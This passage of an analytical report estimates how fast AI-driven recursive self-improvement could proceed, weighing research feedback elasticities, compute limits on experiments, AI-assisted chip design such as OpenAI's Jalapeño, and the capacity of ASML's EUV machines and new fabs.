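Whitfill and Wu are also among the nine economists and AI researchers behind a different approach, which doesn't require knowing σ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback is now. In their basic loop, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort makes algorithms more efficient. Progress can accelerate without any more people or chips if:

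return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their figures imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, research effort must double to produce the next doubling of efficiency, so those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

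For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that another model, Mythos Preview, makes them about four times as productive, which would be a gain of 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

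That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. An average over 16 points hides any recent change. For example, if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, including post-training, improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough.

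Other corrections point the opposite way. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. Their condition omits experimental compute, but a shortage of it would make research effort respond less to capability. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power. If σ is 1, this suggests that making people four times as productive would raise research effort only 1.6-fold (the cube root of four), or 3% per point over 16 points.

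The same correction applies to *r*, the returns to software research. With chips fixed and σ equal to 1, Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates by three, which lowers the central values from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Progress would then slow down even with no ceiling on research effort. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, already allows for fixed chips. As AI labour becomes abundant, the penalty for fixed chips shrinks if σ is above 1 and grows if σ is below 1.

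*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a more recent estimate. In its model, AI has to take over more research tasks and perform each one with less computing power, because automating more tasks without efficiency gains would only spread the same chips more thinly. Software progress accelerated in 49% of simulations, and the median return from efficiency was 1.07, barely above the level needed. Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity between research tasks is only 0.61, but acceleration remains possible because AI keeps taking over tasks that people would otherwise hold up.

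Tadepalli counts the chips that run AI researchers but deliberately leaves out those that run experiments. Including them would make acceleration harder. If experiments accounted for just a tenth of research effort and σ between experiments and labour was 1, the return of 1.07 would fall to 0.96. The two uses also compete for the same chips, so on a fixed stock, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

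### More experiments from the same chips

Eth and Davidson argue that better software can ease the compute bottleneck by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power for research and each experiment uses one unit. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run 200 of the same experiments.

But the better algorithms will also double the effective compute of the company's next frontier model. If a useful experiment has to be 1% of the size of the frontier model, it will still take one unit, and the company can still run only 100. So the reply works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that keep shrinking relative to the frontier model.

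Davidson thinks history shows that AI research can advance on a fixed stock of chips. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. He sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed as a result. In an online discussion of Forethought's essay, a commenter objected that each company could have kept its own number of experiments steady by spending more on research as its training runs grew. Davidson thought training had grown faster than research even within companies, but said he wasn't confident. Neither gave figures for research compute, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess them.

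Another participant said that computing power for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by three or four. If σ were well below 1, the participant argued, companies should by now have so much of one input that more of it would be worthless, but they still want more of both. Davidson agreed that this is evidence against a low σ for computing power, but thought it was weaker evidence against a low σ for near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

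The same participant imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The participant argued that this company would probably progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps a tenth as fast, and that it would be a strange coincidence if better thinking stopped helping at the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, but noted that such a company might have more chips than its staff could use, whereas real AI researchers keep asking for more.

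### How much small experiments can teach

Many important ideas in AI needed little computing power. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, used a single machine with eight chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computation in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or with hardware no more powerful than eight H100s.

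However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if the trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would need 10²⁴ calculations and about 1,000 H100s. Colossus 2, which had the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s in October 2025, could run 280 projects of that size at once, and each would take about 12 days at the chips' full speed. A fixed stock of chips could therefore support many projects at first, but if requirements kept growing at the same rate, the site could complete only about a sixteenth as many three years later.

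Some of this growth probably occurred because researchers tend to use the chips they have, and Barnett expects that a shortage would push them towards smaller experiments. The requirements also grew more slowly than training compute, which has risen four- to fivefold a year according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite. So successful experiments have been getting smaller relative to the frontier, as Davidson's argument requires. But Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, and those could easily use more compute than the original work.

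Large-scale tests matter because some algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and check. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of nearly 100-fold and less than eightfold. Researchers limited to small experiments would have underestimated many of these improvements, unless they tested several sizes and extrapolated correctly.

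### Whether AI can choose better experiments

AI researchers could also get more from each chip by choosing experiments well, and there is now some direct evidence that they do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while another AI system, the same one in every test, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models on eight research tasks with the best attempts of 24 human experts, who used the same coding system.

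The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. At recent rates, the world's supply of computing power takes about 11 months to grow that much. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, much faster than chip supply has grown.

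The models' final results have improved far more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' scores about every 15 months since 2023, with no acceleration. So the newest models match the experts much sooner than before, but don't get correspondingly further in the time left. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. And 40 hours on one H100 is about 7,000 times less computation than Barnett's figure for a typical innovation in 2028, so the results are weak evidence about near-frontier experiments.

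Other tests suggest that AI agents doing research still waste a lot of computing power. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an agent's papers averaged a review score of 4.51 on A6000 chips and 4.26 on much faster H100s. The limit was poor experimental design, so better thinking could have improved the results on the same hardware. *ComputeWise* (2026) examined 24 runs in which AI agents kept their chips busy at least 90% of the time, and 16 of them still exceeded a waste threshold set in advance. The study had selected tasks on which waste persisted, so the usual share could be lower. Cutting waste would usefully boost AI research on a fixed stock of chips, but a company can eliminate the same waste only once.

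### An experiment that could decide between the two estimates

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Using AI labour instead of human labour would make this experiment cheaper. Companies could spend even less by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

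Doubling the labour is too small a change to reveal much, though. It raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, by the formula at the start of this section, and a manager could hardly guess the difference. Ten times the labour raises effort 1.8-fold and 4.3-fold, respectively, and 100 times the labour raises it about twofold and 30-fold. A company can't hire 100 times as many people for an experiment, but it could run 100 times as many AI researchers on a small project. It would have to count the chips that run the AI researchers separately from the chips they use for experiments.

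The company would also have to find out whether the improvements work in large models, because Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on this. It could test each team's best ideas in training runs 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger than the team's own experiments. If teams with abundant AI labour and few chips found ideas that still helped in the larger runs, software could advance a long way without more hardware. The software loop would have to wait for more chips if only the teams with large computing budgets found such ideas. Ho and Whitfill propose similar tests, but point out that a test at frontier scale needs enough computing power for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

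## How quickly a new chip design can reach data centres

A company that needs more computing power can design a better chip for existing factories instead of waiting for a new one, and AI can help with the design. But a factory still has to make the chip, and engineers still have to test and install it. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a good example of how long each step takes, because OpenAI used its own models to help design it and many of the dates are public.

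### Jalapeño from architecture to data centre

Jalapeño is an inference chip, which means it runs trained models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI didn't design it to train new ones and still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers. Jalapeño could therefore run AI models that do research, but it would help with pretraining only by freeing up other chips.

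OpenAI designed the chip's architecture and the surrounding system with a team that averaged fewer than 100 people, and Broadcom did most of the physical design. TSMC makes the chip on the same manufacturing process as Nvidia's Rubin, so nobody had to develop a new one.

| Date | Step | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring and design work | 0 |
| Late 2024 | The architecture takes shape | 3–5 |
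| Early 2025 | Engineers write the first circuit code | 7 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 16 |
| May 2026 | The first chips come back from the fab | 22 |
| End of 2026 | Planned first use in data centres | 29 |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned production | 41 |

The start, tape-out and production dates come from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports the architecture date from OpenAI's presentation. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) gives the month the first chips arrived.

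When OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño in June, it gave a much shorter figure of nine months from initial design to tape-out. That period began when engineers wrote the first register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes a chip's circuits, so it excludes the earlier architecture work and all of the manufacturing after tape-out. OpenAI's summary of the announcement nevertheless called it "design to production".

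The speed of a feedback loop depends on when the chip starts to do useful work. Jalapeño will have taken about 29 months if OpenAI meets its target for the end of 2026, and nearly three and a half years by the time TSMC has made most of the planned chips. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* similarly warns that a chip that reaches tape-out in nine months takes longer to become a product.

### How much of the speed came from AI

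Even 16 months is fast for a company's first chip. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, says the old baseline was 18 months to two years, often for teams that could reuse earlier designs. Nine months is at most half that. But if the baseline also includes hiring and architecture, it should be compared with 16 months, which is only two to eight months shorter.

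AI wasn't the only thing that saved time. Ho says his team made "pragmatic trade-offs" and avoided difficult features such as stacking circuits in three dimensions or building optical connections into the chip's package. Shan and colleagues also credit heavy spending and a very strong team. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, so the number of months AI saved is unknown.

In Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años*, Chris Leary of OpenAI explains that AI was much better at the parts of chip design that resemble programming. OpenAI's engineers used XLS, an open-source Google tool that lets them describe circuits in something close to an ordinary programming language and converts the result into circuit code. AI was less useful for arranging the circuits on the chip and routing the wires between them, most of which Broadcom did with its own methods.

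OpenAI used standard commercial tools for the final checks before tape-out, including checks that signals arrive on time. Ho says there is no real alternative to these tools today. This makes chip design harder to speed up than programming.

### From tape-out to working racks

Six months passed between tape-out and the arrival of the first chips. That time covered mask-making, wafer processing and packaging.

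Wafer processing probably took most of that time. If a chip has 80 patterned layers and the fab spends an average of a day and a half on each, processing takes 120 days, which leaves about two months for everything else.

Engineers then had to get the chips working and write software for them. By late June, samples were running an OpenAI model in the lab at their intended speed and power. (ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI's coding system was running on the chip in "early 2026", which is hard to reconcile with chips that arrived in May.) In late August, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company was still qualifying the chip for production and preparing to operate it at scale.

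Shan and colleagues date the tape-out of Nvidia's Rubin, including its packaging, to October 2025, and Rubin systems began shipping to customers about ten months later. OpenAI allowed about 13 months from tape-out to first use. A year is therefore a reasonable round figure for this stage when a chip uses an existing manufacturing process.

In *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, Peddie gives the near-term deployment goal as 100 megawatts, about a tenth of the capacity of the largest AI data centre. Broadcom had started shipping the chip by early September, but larger deployments need data centre space. On December 1, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report, which Reuters couldn't verify, that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a leased data centre. More than a year after tape-out, the owner was still negotiating the loans to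 build it out.

### Yearly releases from three-year projects

A chip company can release a new chip every year even if each one takes three years to develop. It needs three design teams that start a year apart, so that each year one team is finishing, another is halfway through and the third is beginning.

But yearly releases don't shorten the feedback loop to a year. AI running on a chip released in 2026 can help from the start only with a design that begins that year and comes out in 2029. It can help the other two teams with their remaining work.

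OpenAI's projects overlap in the same way. By about September 2026, its second chip was approaching tape-out and its third was in development, while Jalapeño had yet to enter a data centre. The second chip's designers therefore had only a few months to learn from working Jalapeño chips, and almost none of the AI that helped them could have run on Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues point out that the models that helped design Jalapeño ran on Nvidia's chips. The third chip is probably the first that could benefit much from AI running on Jalapeño.

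Late changes can shorten the loop somewhat. OpenAI said its engineers made major changes to Jalapeño up to the day they froze the RTL code, so a new model could still improve the chip late in its design. OpenAI had several such chances during the project, which started with o3-mini in early 2025 and ended with early versions of GPT-6 Astra, a model that could work directly with circuit code. After tape-out, though, a better model can change the chip only through a redesign.

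A company that designs chips faster also may not release them more often. Ho doubts that OpenAI will repeat Jalapeño's pace in back-to-back projects, because the underlying technologies won't be ready. He also wouldn't replace a fleet of chips for a 2% improvement.

### Better circuits from AI

In November 2026, OpenAI published more detailed results in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The company estimates that changes its models proposed reduced the logic area of Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13% and of its matrix unit by about 10%. These units do most of the chip's arithmetic. OpenAI says the changes work in the finished chips. At a conference in August, it had given a figure of 8% for the vector unit, so the estimate may depend on which changes OpenAI counts.

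The savings for the whole chip are smaller because, as Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* notes, the percentages apply to individual blocks of logic. If the vector unit took up 10% of the chip and the matrix unit 30%, the two savings would free 4.3% of its area. The same percentage improvement to a still smaller part would have even less effect on the whole chip. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that AI improved one of Jalapeño's multipliers by 56% compared with a human design, but the matrix unit that AI helped design shrank by only 10%.

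OpenAI also worked with AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips. OpenAI's model rewrote circuits in AMD's flagship graphics processor, a type of chip that also runs AI, and improved their combined power, performance and area by up to 14%, even though AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised them. The 14% figure is the best result. OpenAI calls this about a year of progress in less than five months, but doesn't explain how it calculated that. The work is still better evidence than a benchmark score, because AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacturing and saved others for future versions.

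In a separate test, OpenAI gave five of its models two small open-source processors and asked for designs that could execute more instructions per second. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest, had the highest average score on both. All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one, but this may be partly because the new designs could leave out features that the test didn't reward. Both processors are far simpler than an AI accelerator, and the test measured design quality rather than time saved.

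### Chips designed in days

Some start-ups claim much faster design. Architect Labs says its AI took less than two weeks to design Redwood, an AI accelerator, after two human architects had written the specification. The AI generated the circuits, checked them and wrote the chip's basic software. Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip that users can reprogram to imitate other circuits. Architect Labs had not sent it for manufacture when Tom's Hardware described it. The claim that Redwood is 3.4 times as energy-efficient as a small Nvidia computer is based on a projection for a manufactured version.

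Verkor, another start-up, reported that its AI system designed a simple processor in 12 hours. Neither time includes manufacturing. The two projects also don't show that AI could design a large accelerator in days, since Jalapeño needed advanced memory, a complex package and connections to thousands of other chips as well.

Google's AlphaChip has a longer record in production. It uses reinforcement learning to decide where to place blocks of circuits, and Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it had helped lay out three generations of Google's AI chips. Researchers outside Google have argued that older placement methods and commercial tools can do as well or better. Google replied that their tests left out the system's training on earlier chips and gave it too little computing power. Google's use of AlphaChip suggests that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but doesn't show whether they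 are better than the alternatives. Placement is only one step in chip design, so even a large advantage there might save little time overall.

### Faster cycles and larger gains

AI can help chip design by shortening the time until the next chip or by making that chip better. OpenAI's results with AMD are mainly improvements to the chip, even though "a year of progress in less than five months" sounds like a shorter cycle. Unless AMD releases its processor earlier, customers will get a better chip on the same date.

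A larger improvement in each chip can raise performance as quickly as a shorter development cycle. Suppose a company develops chips one at a time, takes 36 months over each, and doubles performance each time. If AI made every new chip 14% better than it would otherwise have been, performance would rise 2.28-fold per cycle and double about every 30 months. Cutting almost six months from each cycle would produce the same growth. But AI would have to add another 14% in every generation, and to the performance of the whole chip rather than just selected circuits.

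To show that cycles are getting shorter, a company would need to publish the dates of first design work, tape-out, first chips and large-scale use for several similar chips. OpenAI's next two chips will help show whether this is happening, though their designers can reuse work from Jalapeño and would probably work faster even without better AI.

Evidence of a larger gain would require comparing complete chips designed with and without AI, on the same manufacturing process and with the same memory. OpenAI's headline result, that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems, can't isolate what AI contributed, because Jalapeño also has newer memory and OpenAI built it specifically for inference. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin a fairer comparison, and they find that Jalapeño beats it on output per megawatt but is about level on output per dollar. They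 also note that OpenAI supplied all the figures, though they watched some of the tests in person.

### The limit on faster design

However fast design becomes, the total time can't fall below the time that everything else takes:

total time = design time ÷ design speed-up + remaining time

Suppose design takes 24 months, and manufacturing, testing and installation take another 12.

| Design speed-up | Design time (months) | Total time (months) | Overall speed-up |
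|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 36 | 1 |
| 2 times | 12 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 14.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 0.24 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| Instant | 0 | 12 | 3 |

Speeding up design tenfold, from 24 months to 2.4, saves 21.6 months, but a second tenfold speed-up saves only about two more. Once design takes 2.4 months, halving it would save 1.2 months, while halving the 12 months taken by the other steps would save six.

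Jalapeño's dates imply a smaller possible speedup. Design took 16 months, and first use was due 13 months later, so instant design would have made the whole project about 2.2 times as fast. The figure falls to about 1.6 if the project is counted as ending when most of the chips exist, in late 2027.

A tenfold speed-up of the whole design stage may also be unrealistic, because part of it is spent waiting for simulations and final checks. If these took four of the 24 months and AI made only the other 20 months of work ten times faster, design would take six months and the full cycle 18.

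Faster design also lets architects fit a chip more closely to the AI models it will run. In the 36-month cycle, they have to guess what models will need three years later, but with tenfold faster design they have to look ahead only 14 months.

### Shortening the time after tape-out

AI has already shortened some of the work after tape-out, especially programming the new chip. According to Infobae, OpenAI's internal models raised the speed of one important routine from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. The size of the improvement isn't very informative because the starting point was so low, but getting near the limit in less than two days is impressive. OpenAI's team also took only two months to get three open-weight models (one of them OpenAI's own) running well on Jalapeño, although they weren't in the original production plan for the chip.

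Companies can do some of this work before they have the chips. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5%, so engineers can test software without the hardware. For other suppliers' chips, it can start the work on early systems. AMD says OpenAI had access to its new Helios racks for several months before deployment, which gave engineers time to prepare the software.

Avoiding redesigns could save more time. A redesign usually requires new masks and another manufacturing run, although the fab can sometimes save time by changing only the wiring on partly finished wafers. If a redesign takes six months and better checking reduces the chance of needing one from 60% to 20%, the average saving is 2.4 months.

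Companies also redesign chips to improve their performance. By August 2026, TSMC was already making a second version of Jalapeño, which Shan and colleagues expected to deliver about 25% more performance per watt than the first. Tom's Hardware suggests that the original design may have contained oversights. A company that always used the first version of a chip to save time would miss improvements like this one.

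A fab can also give urgent wafers priority. Wafers spend much of their time waiting for machines, so if waiting took up half of a 120-day cycle, priority could save up to two months. This works well for a small batch of test chips but much less well for mass production, because every wafer that moves ahead delays another, and giving all wafers priority would save no time.

Simpler chips would take less time to design, package and test. Ho's team simplified its chip by avoiding three-dimensional stacking, but still used the newest memory because performance depended on it. A company could also skip manufacturing by running its designs on reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, as Architect Labs did with Redwood. However, FPGAs are much slower and less efficient than chips made for one purpose, so they are more useful for testing designs than for running AI at scale.

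None of these measures helps if the data centre isn't ready. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that the company could ship "significantly more" chips but wasn't sure that customers could install them on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). He mentioned construction delays and a shortage of memory, which customers buy separately. Broadcom expected to ship $350 billion worth of AI chips in two years, but didn't necessarily expect them all to be running by then.

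Even OpenAI's second chip will probably take more than a year to reach large-scale use after tape-out, when its design is finished. The chip was nearing tape-out in September 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* reports that OpenAI could deploy more than 5 gigawatts of the next generation of Jalapeño in 2028. This estimate depends on the two being the same chip.

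## How quickly chip-making machines and factories can be added

A company that wants far more chips eventually needs more machines and factories, however good its designs are, so the supply of machines limits how fast hardware can grow. ASML has sold nearly all the EUV machines it can make in 2027, so most of those that chipmakers order now will arrive in 2028 or later. Supply could still grow quickly despite the wait, because ASML hopes to make two and a half times as many EUV machines in 2028 as it shipped in 2025. That plan doesn't depend on a breakthrough in AI.

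### What an EUV machine does

An EUV machine prints the smallest features of a chip. Its laser hits droplets of molten tin, turning them into a hot plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The light bounces off a mask that carries the pattern for one layer, and more mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, print the coarser layers. The most advanced of these are immersion machines, which shine the light through a film of water.

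ASML's current standard EUV machine prints one layer on 230 wafers an hour. If a chip had 20 EUV layers, one machine running nonstop could print them all on about 100,000 wafers a year.

ASML assembles the machines from other companies' parts. It had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*. The German company Zeiss makes the optics. A finished machine weighs about 180 tons. ASML sold 17 of them for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly €240 million each.

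Epoch AI allows 12 to 18 months for delivery of a chip-making machine. Assembly takes only four or five of those months, according to a Samsung engineer who develops AI systems for one of the company's American fabs. The rest is spent waiting for parts and a place in the queue. Setting up the machine in a fab takes another three or four months.

### ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028

In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% in 2028. The 2025 figure in the table comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

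| Year | Standard EUV machines | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | – |
| 2026 | About 65 | 48% |
| 2027 (planned) | About 85 | 30% |
| 2028 (under study) | About 110 | 30% |

These targets have been rising. Early in the year, ASML's managers said there was "plenty of time" to deal with demand for 2027, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. In April, ASML (2026) was aiming for at least 60 machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. In October, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026) that two increases of 30% wouldn't be enough. Customers were already asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

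Fouquet told analysts in July that ASML could reach 110 machines a year without new buildings by making better use of its existing clean rooms, the dust-free halls where it assembles the machines (Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). On the same call, Roger Dassen, the finance chief, described 85 machines as a balance between what customers wanted and what ASML had asked of itself and its suppliers. If customers wanted considerably more, he said, ASML would have to go back to its whole supply chain.

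The new machines are also faster. Dassen expected ASML's 2027 shipments to add about 45% more wafer capacity than its 2026 shipments, with only 30% more machines.

That is still much slower than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold. Better chips and a larger share of the world's wafers for AI make up the difference. But if AI chips used a fifth of all advanced wafers, their share could grow at most fivefold, which would leave none for phones and laptops.

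### More wafers from the machines in place

Chipmakers can add capacity fastest by upgrading machines they already own. ASML sells upgrades that let an installed machine process more wafers in the same space, and Tom's Hardware says these are considerably faster than buying new machines or building fabs. Chipmakers evidently agree, since ASML's revenue from upgrades and service reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million above its forecast.

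The gain from each upgrade can be small, but gains add up over several years. ASML recently raised the speed of its current model from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, an increase of less than 5%. The previous model processed 160 an hour, the next will process 260, and ASML expects to reach 330 by 2031 with a more powerful light source. A fab gets the full benefit only if its other machines can keep up.

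Better yield also produces more working chips from the same machines. If engineers raise the share of a fab's chips that work from 70% to 80%, the fab gets 14% more working chips from the same number of wafers. The Samsung engineer works on this, using AI to trace defects to their causes and to prevent accidents that ruin many wafers at once. The potential gains are largest for a new process with poor yield, because once 90% of chips work, reaching 100% would add only 11%.

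### New machines and new fabs

If an existing fab has spare room, a chipmaker can order more machines for it. Epoch AI estimates that delivery, installation and raising yield to a good level take about two years in total. The clean room also has to be ready for the machines. Futurum Group reported that ASML's 2026 deliveries would fall mostly in the second half of the year, partly because customers were still preparing their clean rooms.

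A chipmaker without spare room has to build a new factory, or fab. The Samsung engineer estimates that an advanced fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. TSMC expected construction in Arizona to take about three years, somewhat longer than the US average. Permits can add more time. US federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle now.

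A chipmaker can order machines early in a factory's construction, and they may arrive by the time the clean room opens, so adding the two lead times together would overstate the delay. If the chipmaker waits until the building is finished to order them, an expensive clean room will sit empty for a year or more.

### The shortage of memory chips

AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. More processors are therefore little use without more DRAM. In April 2026, memory makers told ASML that they had sold all they could make that year and expected shortages to continue beyond it. By October, ASML's customers expected demand to exceed supply until at least 2028.

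Memory makers can respond by giving more of their existing output to AI. This is quicker than building a fab, but high-bandwidth memory takes more wafers than ordinary memory, and high prices for ordinary memory give manufacturers a reason to keep making it. ASML's managers said in July that manufacturers had recently moved some production from high-bandwidth to ordinary memory because ordinary memory had become so expensive.

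To increase total output, memory makers need more machines. They are adding equipment to existing fabs and planning several very large new ones, which will open in stages over the coming years. ASML expects its sales of systems to memory makers to rise by more than 75% in 2026, compared with over 25% for makers of advanced processors, according to Statementdog's transcript. The newest kinds of DRAM also use more EUV layers than earlier ones, so each wafer needs more time on EUV machines.

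AI companies need both processors and memory, and an EUV machine that goes to a memory fab can't print processors. Competition for the machines is therefore tighter than it would seem from the number of AI processors alone. If an AI system designed a processor that needed half as much memory, it could relieve the shortage years before any new fab opened.

### New processes and new kinds of machine

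Copying a manufacturing process that already works is easier than developing a new one. Leading-edge fabs have usually needed one to two years to get good yields from a new process, according to the Samsung engineer. A process has thousands of steps, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Some defects appear only when the fab is making a thousand wafers a day, so a successful test batch doesn't guarantee successful production.

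A new generation of lithography machine takes far longer. ASML's latest generation, High-NA EUV, uses the same light as the standard machines but has a higher numerical aperture, which means that its mirrors gather light from a wider range of angles:

smallest feature ∝ wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 lets the machine print features 40% smaller in a single exposure. ASML started the programme more than ten years ago and delivered the first machine that met its full specification in 2025.

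Even then, chipmakers weren't ready to switch. By July 2026, Intel was using High-NA in volume production for certain layers of some laptop processors. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel can print these layers with either generation of machine and get matching yields. Samsung plans to start with memory chips in 2028. TSMC, which makes most AI chips, plans to start in 2030 or 2031, roughly five years after the machine first met its specification.

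Part of this delay was a commercial choice. TSMC had called the machines too expensive, and a chipmaker can get similar results by printing a layer several times on standard machines. ASML replied that High-NA would become cheaper per wafer once it was as reliable as the older generation. ASML, TSMC and other chipmakers are also working on masks twice as wide as today's, which they expect to introduce in the first half of the 2030s.

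High-NA machines still use EUV light. A successor that used a different kind of light, or none, would need its own source, optics, masks and coatings, which makes Ord's estimate of decades easier to believe. AI could speed up the research, but customers would still want to see the machine run reliably for a long time before using it in a fab.

### A Samsung engineer's estimate

The Samsung engineer has tried to estimate how much all this would speed up if AI could suddenly do every kind of digital office work at ten times human speed. SEMI, a chip industry association, projects that capacity for advanced chips (those made with 7-nanometre or finer processes) will grow by 14% a year. The engineer thinks AI would increase that rate by only 20% to 30% over the next two to three years, to between 16.8% and 18.2%. For chips of all kinds, growth would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%.

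At 14% a year, advanced-chip capacity grows by 48% in three years. At the engineer's higher rates, it grows by 59% to 65%. The extra thinking would therefore leave the world with only 8% to 11% more capacity than it would otherwise have had.

The engineer expects AI to remove nearly every constraint on office work, including the planning of fabs and the analysis of defects. What remains is physical:

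- ASML can't quickly make many more machines, because its suppliers need time to grind optics, build other specialised parts and expand their own plants.
- Engineers can't raise yield by analysis alone. They have to process real wafers, see what fails, change the settings and try again, and one run can take months.
- Construction has a necessary order, since nobody can install machines in a building without a roof. Bad weather causes delays, and concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength.
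- Engineers must run new equipment for weeks or months to find faults that appear only with time.

(The engineer gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is correct. ASML's sales of new lithography machines of every type, 67 in the first quarter of 2026, are closer to the quarterly one.)

The engineer has spent more than three years building AI for fabs and is 70–80% confident in this account of the obstacles, but describes the 20–30% growth figure as ultimately a guess. The figure isn't calculated from the obstacles and could as easily have been 10% or 60%.

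The three-year period is also much of the reason the effect is small. If AI persuaded ASML and its suppliers to expand on the first day, and the extra machines arrived after 18 months, installation would take another three months and the first wafers another four. The machines would produce nothing for 25 months and contribute only in the last 11. Equipment this slow should be expected to have a small effect over three years, and that is weak evidence about its effect over the next three.

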